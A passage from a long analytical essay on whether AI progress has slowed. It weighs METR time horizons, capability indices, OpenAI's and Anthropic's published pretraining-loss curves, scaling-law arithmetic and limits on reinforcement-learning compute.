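On the revised figures, GPT-5 was the larger step as well as the faster one. But METR did not rerun GPT-3, because that would have required large changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so GPT-3's nine-second horizon comes from the old set of tasks. The two steps would be equal if that horizon fell to about 3.4 seconds, a cut of more than 60%. That is a bigger change than METR made to its estimates for GPT-4 or GPT-5, but its estimate for another version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

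METR made a further correction in March. It had been fitting its curves with a penalty that made them slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In the same analysis, other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. If both reductions applied in full to GPT-5 and neither applied to GPT-4, GPT-5 would still be about 5.0 doublings ahead of GPT-4.

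The choice of tasks affects the estimate more than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals are 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5, so the step could be anywhere from 4.1 doublings (6.9 to 117 minutes) to 8.2 (1.6 to 480 minutes). That range exaggerates the uncertainty, since an unusual mix of tasks would probably shift both models in the same direction. The figures are too rough to establish that GPT-5 was the larger step, but they make it hard to argue that it was much smaller, at least in the kind of software work METR tests.

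### How much had already arrived

Most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was already present in o3, which the public had been using for months by August 2025. On the original scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o1 at 2.28, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The step from GPT-4 to o3 accounts for 0.91 of the total gain of 1.05 units, or 87%. METR's revised time horizon for o3 is 121 minutes, which accounts for 5.1 of the 5.9 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 86%.

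The step from o3 to GPT-5 was small partly because OpenAI released GPT-5 only 113 days after o3. A gain of 0.14 units in that time is about 0.45 a year, almost exactly OpenAI's average pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That is somewhat below the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models from all companies.

The name made this mistake easy. OpenAI had shown o3's results in December 2024, and Lovely thinks it could have called that model GPT-5, and that the name would probably have seemed more deserved. Peter Wildeford recalls o3's scores as shocking when OpenAI first showed them, in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*. o3's release the following spring was something of a letdown. By August, people expected scores at that level.

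Mowshowitz concedes that the direct jump from GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5 was nowhere near as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but he complains that critics left out everything in between. He quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought that the best models had improved more between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and o3 in April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

METR's time horizons support Ball's claim only after the revision. The revised horizons are 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 121 minutes for o3, a gain of 5.1 doublings, compared with 4.5 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The original horizons were 8.5 and 94 minutes, a gain of only 3.5 doublings. Ball was also talking about usefulness, which a time horizon only partly measures.

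Others in Mowshowitz's collection defended GPT-5 without claiming that it was as large a step as GPT-4. One commentator, Simeon, thought each GPT generation had been a smaller jump in capability than the one before, but a larger jump in usefulness. He reasoned that many uses require a model to be reliable in rare and awkward cases, and that a small gain in reliability can make several of them possible at once. Lovely leans the other way, arguing that the first models that could follow instructions opened up an enormous range of uses, leaving fewer new ones for later gains to add. Neither offers a measurement, and both could be right about different users.

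Mowshowitz attributes GPT-5's bad reception to a "reverse DeepSeek moment." In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that he considers good but well behind the best. People thought it had cost much less to make than it had. They also liked the app, which displayed the model's reasoning, and talked of Chinese momentum, and many concluded that China had caught up. He argues that the same influences worked in reverse for GPT-5. People assumed it had cost far more than it did, their first experience of it was poor, and it arrived just after a release from Anthropic.

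The parallel helps explain how a crowd could underrate a model, but it doesn't show that this crowd did. For evidence that it did, Mowshowitz points to the quality of the models. He notes that "GPT-5" covered at least three of them, a fast one, a reasoning one and a more expensive Pro version, and that at least two were the best in their class. In a video that Mowshowitz summarizes, Miles Brundage made the related point that AI improves steadily at any given speed and price, but the improvement looks faster among reasoning models than among quick ones, and faster still among the most expensive. A person who went from free GPT-4o to GPT-5's quick answers was therefore judging a different step from a programmer who went from GPT-4 to GPT-5 Pro.

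### A model that OpenAI did not scale up

According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out a little over five months earlier. This supports Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-5. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. To keep to that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

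Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had begun to improve models more per dollar than pretraining. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a developer could now match the result of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

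According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it had neither the time nor the means. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more compute, more experiments, and high-quality training tasks that people must design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

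This comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because its yearly spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear which compute to count towards GPT-5. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of that model's compute arguably belongs in the total.

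GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a much better test of larger-scale pretraining than GPT-5. Epoch AI suspects that it was an attempt at GPT-5, and the result disappointed OpenAI. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster." Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09, well above GPT-4o but below o1. Skeptics of scaling would have had a stronger argument if they had based it on GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5.

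OpenAI's choice is still weak evidence about scaling. A company that focuses on post-training presumably expects larger gains per dollar from it than from more pretraining. That fits Newport's account of the industry's turn to post-training, but it fits less well with his view that this turn explains GPT-5's modest gains. GPT-4 followed a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute and GPT-5 followed no comparable increase, yet the two steps were similar in size on METR's tasks. Newport could answer that post-training works best on software and that GPT-5's prose or general judgment improved much less, which METR's tasks can't settle.

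### Faster than before, slower than some had hoped

Some of the most careful analyses expressing disappointment came from people who thought AI was advancing quickly. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, compared progress so far that year with what he had thought possible at the start of it. He had seen fairly strong arguments that much more reinforcement learning, on top of larger training runs, would produce very fast progress. In that scenario, the best model would have reached a time horizon of about eight hours by August.

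GPT-5 reached a little over two. The gap is 1.8 doublings, or about eight months at the pace Greenblatt measured for 2025. Companies had greatly increased their reinforcement learning, and several had trained models much bigger than GPT-4, but he had seen no very large jump from either.

Progress was still faster than before. Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. He took this as evidence that progress had not begun to level off shortly after GPT-4. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) similarly noted that AI's ability to work autonomously might have begun to advance faster than the long-term trend.

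He was less sure that the faster pace would last, because the data also fitted a single boost from o3 followed by a return to the historical rate. That worry was reasonable given the figures available at the time, since METR's original horizons for o3 and GPT-5 imply a doubling time of about 204 days between the two models. The revised horizons shorten it to about 137 days, which removes most of the apparent slowdown after o3, although two uncertain estimates so close together are weak evidence.

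Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would be able to do all of AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Later models beat that pace, and METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026.

Greenblatt said that most of his update did not come from GPT-5, though the title of his post could easily suggest otherwise, and that the release had merely prompted him to write up what he had learned from the year as a whole. He was replying to a commenter at Redwood Research who asked whether he was reading too much into a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run rather than as impressive as possible.

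## Did training larger models on more data stop paying off?

Most of the slowdown argument rested on the claim that pretraining larger models on more text no longer brought large improvements. Outsiders could not check this until late 2026. Newport and others who believed it were relying on leaked impressions of Orion and on how finished products felt to use. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The figures support much of what the skeptics believed about OpenAI up to late 2025, but they also show the loss falling quickly in 2026.

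### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI measured every model on the same text, a fixed snapshot of code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki's purpose was to get AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, not to settle the argument about a plateau. He thought adoption was urgent enough to justify giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes his proposal, under which each company would set limits based partly on loss and would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

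The values below and the abilities Pachocki associates with them come from *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The middle column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token.

| Pretraining loss | Probability of the correct token | Abilities at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
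| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning, the basis for o1 and its successors |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68–0.70 (projected) | About 50% | New abilities that people do not yet know how to test |

Pachocki drew these associations after the fact, except for the last row, which is a forecast. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 but could do far more. The models with a loss below 0.8 also had much better post-training than GPT-4, so lower loss cannot fully explain their mathematical ability.

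On his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the individual data points and found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal OpenAI model had a still lower loss.

Cotra and Denain fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. They left the internal model out of the fit.

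The figure of 7.1 is uncertain. The early slope is close to zero, so a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. The ratio would be about 5 with an early slope of 0.032, and 13 with a slope of 0.012. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Techkoll is a Swedish news site that uses AI to write its stories and a human editor to review them.

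The early line also averages over uneven progress. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period from 2022 to February 2026. A line starting at GPT-4 would probably be flatter, which would make the break look sharper.

### Right about OpenAI, wrong as a prediction

The skeptics' account of OpenAI holds up well for 2023 to late 2025. Mowshowitz concludes from the figures that the company's progress then came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Newport had said much the same in August 2025, without these figures. Ilya Sutskever's 2024 remark that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued also fits the flat part of the curve.

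Raschka, on the other hand, sees the figures as evidence for what he "kept saying last year," that pretraining had become boring but was not plateauing. The 2026 models support his claim, but the models OpenAI was selling when he first made it do not, because their loss was barely lower than GPT-4's.

Mowshowitz treats GPT-4.5, a larger model, as the exception to the flat stretch. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. So when OpenAI did pretrain a much bigger model, the model predicted text better, as expected from the scaling law. But the finished product was disappointing, and OpenAI then built GPT-5 with less training compute. The curve after that is flat partly because OpenAI had stopped making its models larger, so it doesn't show what larger models would have achieved.

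Training larger models on more data still lowered the loss, but in 2024 and 2025 OpenAI could get more capability for its money elsewhere. That can change if pretraining gets cheaper or the alternatives run into diminishing returns of their own.

The claim that pretraining had stalled quickly failed as a forecast. Newport thought AI might not get much better for some years without a new method, but OpenAI's loss was falling fast about six months later. His reasoning is easier to defend if the loss fell because OpenAI's researchers discovered better ways to pretrain. That would be the kind of new method he said was needed, though it came sooner than he expected.

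### Two years of problems, then catching up

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, offers the most ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI spent two years trying and failing to scale up pretraining, solved its problems around the start of 2026, and then applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, around the time of the kink in METR's chart.

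gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so this leaves enough time for another full run, or for several that overlapped. OpenAI would also have had computing capacity to spare, because its chips had kept multiplying while its pretrained models stood still. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out of the analysis.

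The long-run average gives gw some support. If OpenAI's best model had a loss of 0.76 in November 2026, the loss would have fallen by 0.15 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about 0.04 a year. It had fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in at most about a year. Over the whole period, OpenAI's pretraining has not been unusually fast, and there was a lot of lost ground to make up. However, two early models make a poor baseline, and the step to GPT-4 may have been unusually large.

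The account also fits what was already known about Orion and GPT-5's smaller scale. Its weak point is the word "failed," because GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss, so at least one scale-up did improve prediction. OpenAI may have held back afterward because large models were too expensive to serve. A backlog would have built up in either case.

If catching up is the main cause of the fast decline in loss, the decline should slow again once the backlog is used up. The unreleased model's loss, which is lower than GPT-6.2's, suggests that this had not happened by November. Another year of models would provide much stronger evidence.

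### Better algorithms or more compute

Catching up still requires more compute or methods that get more out of the same compute. Under the simple scaling law, making training ten times as efficient has the same effect as using ten times the compute, so OpenAI's chart shows only the product of compute and efficiency.

The formula gives a rough idea of how large that product must have been. To go from a loss of L₁ to a loss of L₂, effective compute has to grow by a factor of

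((L₁ − L0)/(L₂ − L0))^(1/b)

With b = 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the effective compute if L0 is zero and more than 1,000 times if L0 is 0.4. Neither number is an estimate for OpenAI, because nobody knows the true L0 for this text and b = 0.05 is only an example. But 100 lies between the two, and each whole-numbered GPT up to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Another 100-fold increase in effective compute, arriving two or three years late and coming partly from better methods, could therefore account for the whole fall.

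In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one participant noted that the first data center campuses to draw a gigawatt for a single AI company would be finished in 2026, citing OpenAI's Abilene site, built with Crusoe and Oracle. The participant expected the added compute to affect models trained through 2027. GPT-5.3 came out too early in 2026 to owe much to a campus completed that year, so the effect is more likely to appear in the later models.

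Brockman's comment about two years of research supports the view that algorithms improved. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, said that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seemed to come from getting more out of each unit of compute. Raschka expects some gains from routine work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. OpenAI could largely settle whether spending or better methods explain the break by publishing the training compute of the same 13 models. Spending explains it if the newer models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 when plotted against compute, but if they lie well below that curve, the methods improved.

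### Help from AI itself

Another possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up the research that produces them. The best evidence concerns a different company, Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusual access to the company judged how much AI was accelerating its work. According to Davidson's summary in *Updates from METR report* (2026), Anthropic's progress had become roughly twice as fast, and METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the change. The growth of Anthropic's training compute had not sped up, so extra hardware is a poor explanation for the company's faster progress.

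Outsiders cannot examine most of the basis for that judgment because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain. According to Davidson, METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

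In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause for Anthropic's speedup than AI assistance: large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that to AI assistance, since the coding agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second boost to the one from reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist argues, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but each company has sped up only once.

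That argument may be right about the index, but it cannot apply to OpenAI's loss, because Pachocki's figures are for models that have not yet been through reinforcement learning. The break in February 2026 must have come from a change in pretraining itself or from something that affects it, such as the use of AI to write and test training code.

Pachocki describes a modest role for AI so far, according to 杨. He says AI systems at OpenAI have begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and he thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in them could come as early as 2027. Since he places the avalanche in the future, he probably doesn't believe that AI has already caused the break. The research behind Spud also goes back two years, when AI agents could do little research. AI help is therefore a more plausible cause of improvements late in 2026 than of the break itself. If it does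 become important, it should steepen the curve, whereas catching up should flatten it.

### A fault in the measurement

Another possibility, which worries the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, and OpenAI admits that its held-out data set is small.

A change of tokenizer is one known problem. The tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model sees it, and OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the newer o200k from GPT-4o onward. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* makes a similar point about perplexity, which is calculated from loss: "I can reduce perplexity just by changing the size of my vocabulary."

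For example, if GPT-4 splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. Suppose a later model predicts the passage exactly as well, but its tokenizer splits the passage into only 900 tokens. Its total loss is also 910, but its average is 910/900, or 1.01 per token, so it looks clearly worse. The 10% reduction in tokens is hypothetical, and the reduction on OpenAI's code may have been much smaller.

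If OpenAI did not correct for this, the newer tokenizer probably raised the measured loss of every model after GPT-4. The chart would then understate the improvement during the flat stretch between 2023 and 2025, which would weaken the skeptics' case. The newer tokenizer would not explain the drop in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The small sample matters less when comparing models, because they all predict the same text. An unusually hard or easy passage moves all their losses in the same direction, so differences between models are more reliable than any single value. The bigger problem is that a small set from one source may not represent other text. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code from one company. If OpenAI put more code into its recent training data, the loss on this set would fall even if the models had become no better at predicting history or law. The date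 of the snapshot also matters. Recent training data includes recent programming libraries and habits, so a model trained on it will predict recent code better than GPT-4 did for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

These effects could exaggerate the fall, perhaps greatly, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. Models with a lower loss also solved problems that earlier ones could not, and Raschka was struck by how closely the curve still tracks how people judge the models when using them.

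### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published its loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR then updated its analysis and noted that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

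So the long stall was probably specific to OpenAI. If good data had run out everywhere in 2024, or if larger models had stopped learning, Anthropic should have stalled too. The steady decline counts against any general limit on pretraining in those years, even though 2024 press reports said that Anthropic had also been disappointed by a large model. It also makes gw's explanation more plausible, because a company that never fell behind would have less catching up to do and so would show a milder break. Two companies are a small sample, and Mowshowitz has called on Google to publish its figures too.

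The curves cannot show which company has the better model, because each company measured loss on its own data and some texts are easier to predict than others. Computer code is full of brackets and repeated names, so a loss of 0.9 on code might reflect a weaker model than a loss of 1.5 on difficult prose. The slopes are also hard to compare, since the same improvement in a model may lower the loss by 0.1 on one text and 0.2 on another. Different tokenizers would distort the comparison further.

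The standard remedy for that last difficulty is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, which makes the result independent of the tokenizer. The companies would still have to agree on a text. If they made it public, it could end up in training data, and a model that has memorized a text predicts it very well. A neutral evaluator could keep the text private, but each company would then need to give that evaluator access to its base models.

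Kaplan finds loss useful for research because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. He is more doubtful about using it as a limit, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic made models much more capable, including on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but barely changed their loss. A company bound only by a limit on loss could therefore keep making its models more capable without ever reaching that limit.

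### Why capability indices show no matching break

The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss has so far not shown up in tests of ability. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index that METR maintains has a corresponding break in its trend, though one would be expected if pretraining is the foundation of everything a model can do. The opposite mismatch occurred two years earlier. According to Epoch AI, capability began to improve faster when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was almost level.

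METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a December 5 note reported by Techkoll. They suggest that a model's score depends on how well its base model predicts each token and how effectively the finished model uses many tokens to work toward an answer. Loss measures the first, but the indices reflect both because they let models write at any length before answering. The researchers think the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

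A hypothetical example shows how this could produce a steady trend. Suppose an index rises 15 points in one year, with 13 points from better use of tokens and 2 from better pretraining. The next year, better use of tokens adds 6 points and better pretraining adds 9. The index again rises 15 points, even though the contribution from pretraining has more than quadrupled.

The hypothesis is plausible and accounts for both mismatches. But nobody measures the two contributions separately, so they can be made to fit almost any smooth curve. A test that allowed only short answers, with no room for reasoning, could disprove it. If the hypothesis is right, scores on such a test should have risen slowly between 2023 and 2025 and much faster in 2026. METR presents the note as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports and does not necessarily reflect the organization's view.

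Alternatively, the break in the loss figures may be partly an artifact, in which case the indices have nothing to match, or the indices may be too imprecise to show a change that began only months ago. Because the indices don't yet show a break, there is reason to be cautious about Mowshowitz's conclusion that the loss figures should make people more confident that AI progress is accelerating. The figures are strong evidence that pretraining at OpenAI sped up, but it is much less certain how much faster that made the finished models improve.

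### Is the data running out?

Twelve days before OpenAI published its figures, a panel of prominent researchers concluded that scaling was reaching its limits. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a group of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired this year's panel of 12, which included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel reasoned that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years, but new, high-quality data is now running short and the compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

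A fuller version of the scaling law shows why a shortage of data would matter:

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. Making the model larger shrinks only the middle term. If D is fixed, the loss can't fall below L0 + B/D^β, however large the model is. This would limit how much pretraining could improve with that data and those methods. The data term also shrinks slowly as D grows. If β = 0.3, doubling the data reduces that term by only about 19%.

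But D depends on more than the number of words on the internet. Developers can filter out poor text, write new text with existing models, use recordings and images, or train on the best material more than once. They can also look for methods that learn more from each token, which lowers B in the formula. Such measures can disappoint, as they did with Orion, which OpenAI trained partly on the output of older models. However, the fall in loss in 2026 shows that whatever had held OpenAI back was temporary.

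OpenAI's test does not show that data has become plentiful, because it consists of code. New training material is easiest to make for code, since a computer can run each program and discard those that fail. No such check exists for a legal argument or a work of history. The panel could therefore be right about high-quality text in general even if OpenAI's loss curve for code keeps falling. Publishing separate loss curves for several kinds of text would be a fair test of the panel's claim.

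The panel's other argument, cost, is stronger, but it supports a different conclusion. Because the scaling law has diminishing returns, a company will at some point run out of money before it runs out of possible improvement. The LessWrong participant who expected more compute in 2026 foresaw this problem. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that a five-gigawatt campus would cost $140 billion for computing equipment and another $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. The participant saw too little talk in 2025 of building such campuses by 2028, and so expected the growth of training compute to slow after 2026.

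Limits of that kind would cause a gradual slowdown in pretraining as each order of chips became harder to finance, but developers could still train better models. The panel also expects smarter algorithms, and some of those may be better ways to pretrain. In that case the loss could keep falling even if the largest training runs stopped growing.

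## Are the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning a one-time boost?

Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, yet its models became far more capable. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools. Skeptics can accept this and still expect progress to slow, because companies were able to expand the new methods so quickly by starting from almost nothing, and they can do that only once.

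### How models improved on the same base

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems that a program can grade. The model attempts each problem many times. Suppose it gets 4 of 16 attempts right, for an average score of 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. Over many rounds, methods that tend to lead to right answers, such as splitting a problem into parts or checking a result, become more common.

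If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. It also gets at most one bit of information from each pass or fail mark, even if the attempt was 10,000 tokens long. In pretraining, 10,000 tokens at a loss of 0.9 nats per token carry about 13,000 bits. The comparison is crude because most of those bits concern details nobody needs, whereas the mark measures what the developer wants.

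Longer reasoning works because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. If it answers immediately, a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps gives the problem more computation and lets later steps build on earlier ones. But the model has to be good at using the extra tokens. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levels off at a time horizon of about ten minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 passes two hours.

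Tools let the model check its work against external feedback. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and try again. This matters most in long tasks, where small errors add up. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. If it fixes half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises only to 99.5%, but it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps, twice as many as before.

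### GPT-4o and o3

The clearest case of improvement without better pretraining comes from Jared Kaplan's December post, which compares OpenAI's losses with capability scores. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) give the figures. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they can differ slightly from Epoch AI's own.

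| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 40.5% for the correct next token, and o3's to 40.6%. The two models use the same tokenizer, which removes one of the main doubts about OpenAI's loss figures. Their abilities were much further apart. Ho and colleagues scored both models, and their formula converts those scores into time horizons of about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and 108 minutes for o3.

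Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI scaled up pretraining instead. The model used about ten times the compute of earlier models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. With reasoning training, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, even though its base model was no better at predicting text.

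Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of that gain. The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim. OpenAI keeps secret which base model each product came from, and the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's reasoning training as a mixture of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on high-quality data. o3 also writes far more tokens before it answers. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from longer reasoning, and the two probably depend on each other.

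The step from o1 to o3 gives a rough idea of how much compute further gains require. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that the company had increased both training compute and reasoning by another order of magnitude, and that reinforcement learning followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. If o1 was the starting point, that tenfold increase produced a gain of 6.5 points, compared with 15.5 points for the step from GPT-4o to o1.

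### Why the extra growth has to end

A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to 50%. Moving the rest could then only double it, and would leave nothing for pretraining. Beyond a 50% share, then, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total training compute.

Suppose total training compute triples every year, and the company increases its compute for reinforcement learning tenfold a year until the share reaches 50%.

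| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Share | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 3% | 290 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 11% | 800 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 37% | 1,700 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 4,050 | 50% | 4,050 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 12,150 | 50% | 12,150 |

Reinforcement learning's share of compute grows by a factor of 10/3 a year, so it rises from 1% to 50% after t years, where (10/3)^t = 50, or about three years and three months. After that, compute for reinforcement learning triples each year instead of growing tenfold. A company that increased it a hundredfold a year would reach the same point in about 13 months. Either way, the extra growth totals a factor of 50, as much as growth in the budget alone would supply in about three and a half years.

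If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of points to a capability index, the yearly gain from this source falls by just over half when the catch-up ends. Progress would then slow, but it would plateau only if the budget also stopped growing or more compute stopped improving the results of reinforcement learning.

The 50% mark is just a round number. A company should keep moving compute until another dollar buys as much capability in one kind of training as in the other. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says reasoning training probably still had higher marginal returns, which would favor moving more compute to it. But reasoning training's share cannot exceed 100%, so the argument still holds, with a slightly later date.

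There are signs that post-training compute had already caught up much of the way with pretraining compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most models before late 2024 used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Two tenfold increases like the one OpenAI described for o3 would close that gap if pretraining stayed constant, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, had probably come close to closing it. In October 2025 Toby Ord estimated that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million, which nobody can afford.

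If those estimates are right, progress should have slowed during 2026. The industry-wide record might not show this at first, because companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. nostalgebraist observes that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 let it catch up with OpenAI and then set the pace. A series of temporary boosts at different companies could look like one lasting acceleration, so each company's own trend is the better test. So far, those trends weigh against a one-time boost, since nostalgebraist describes them as roughly straight after each speedup, with no return to the older, slower pace.

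### The competing hypothesis

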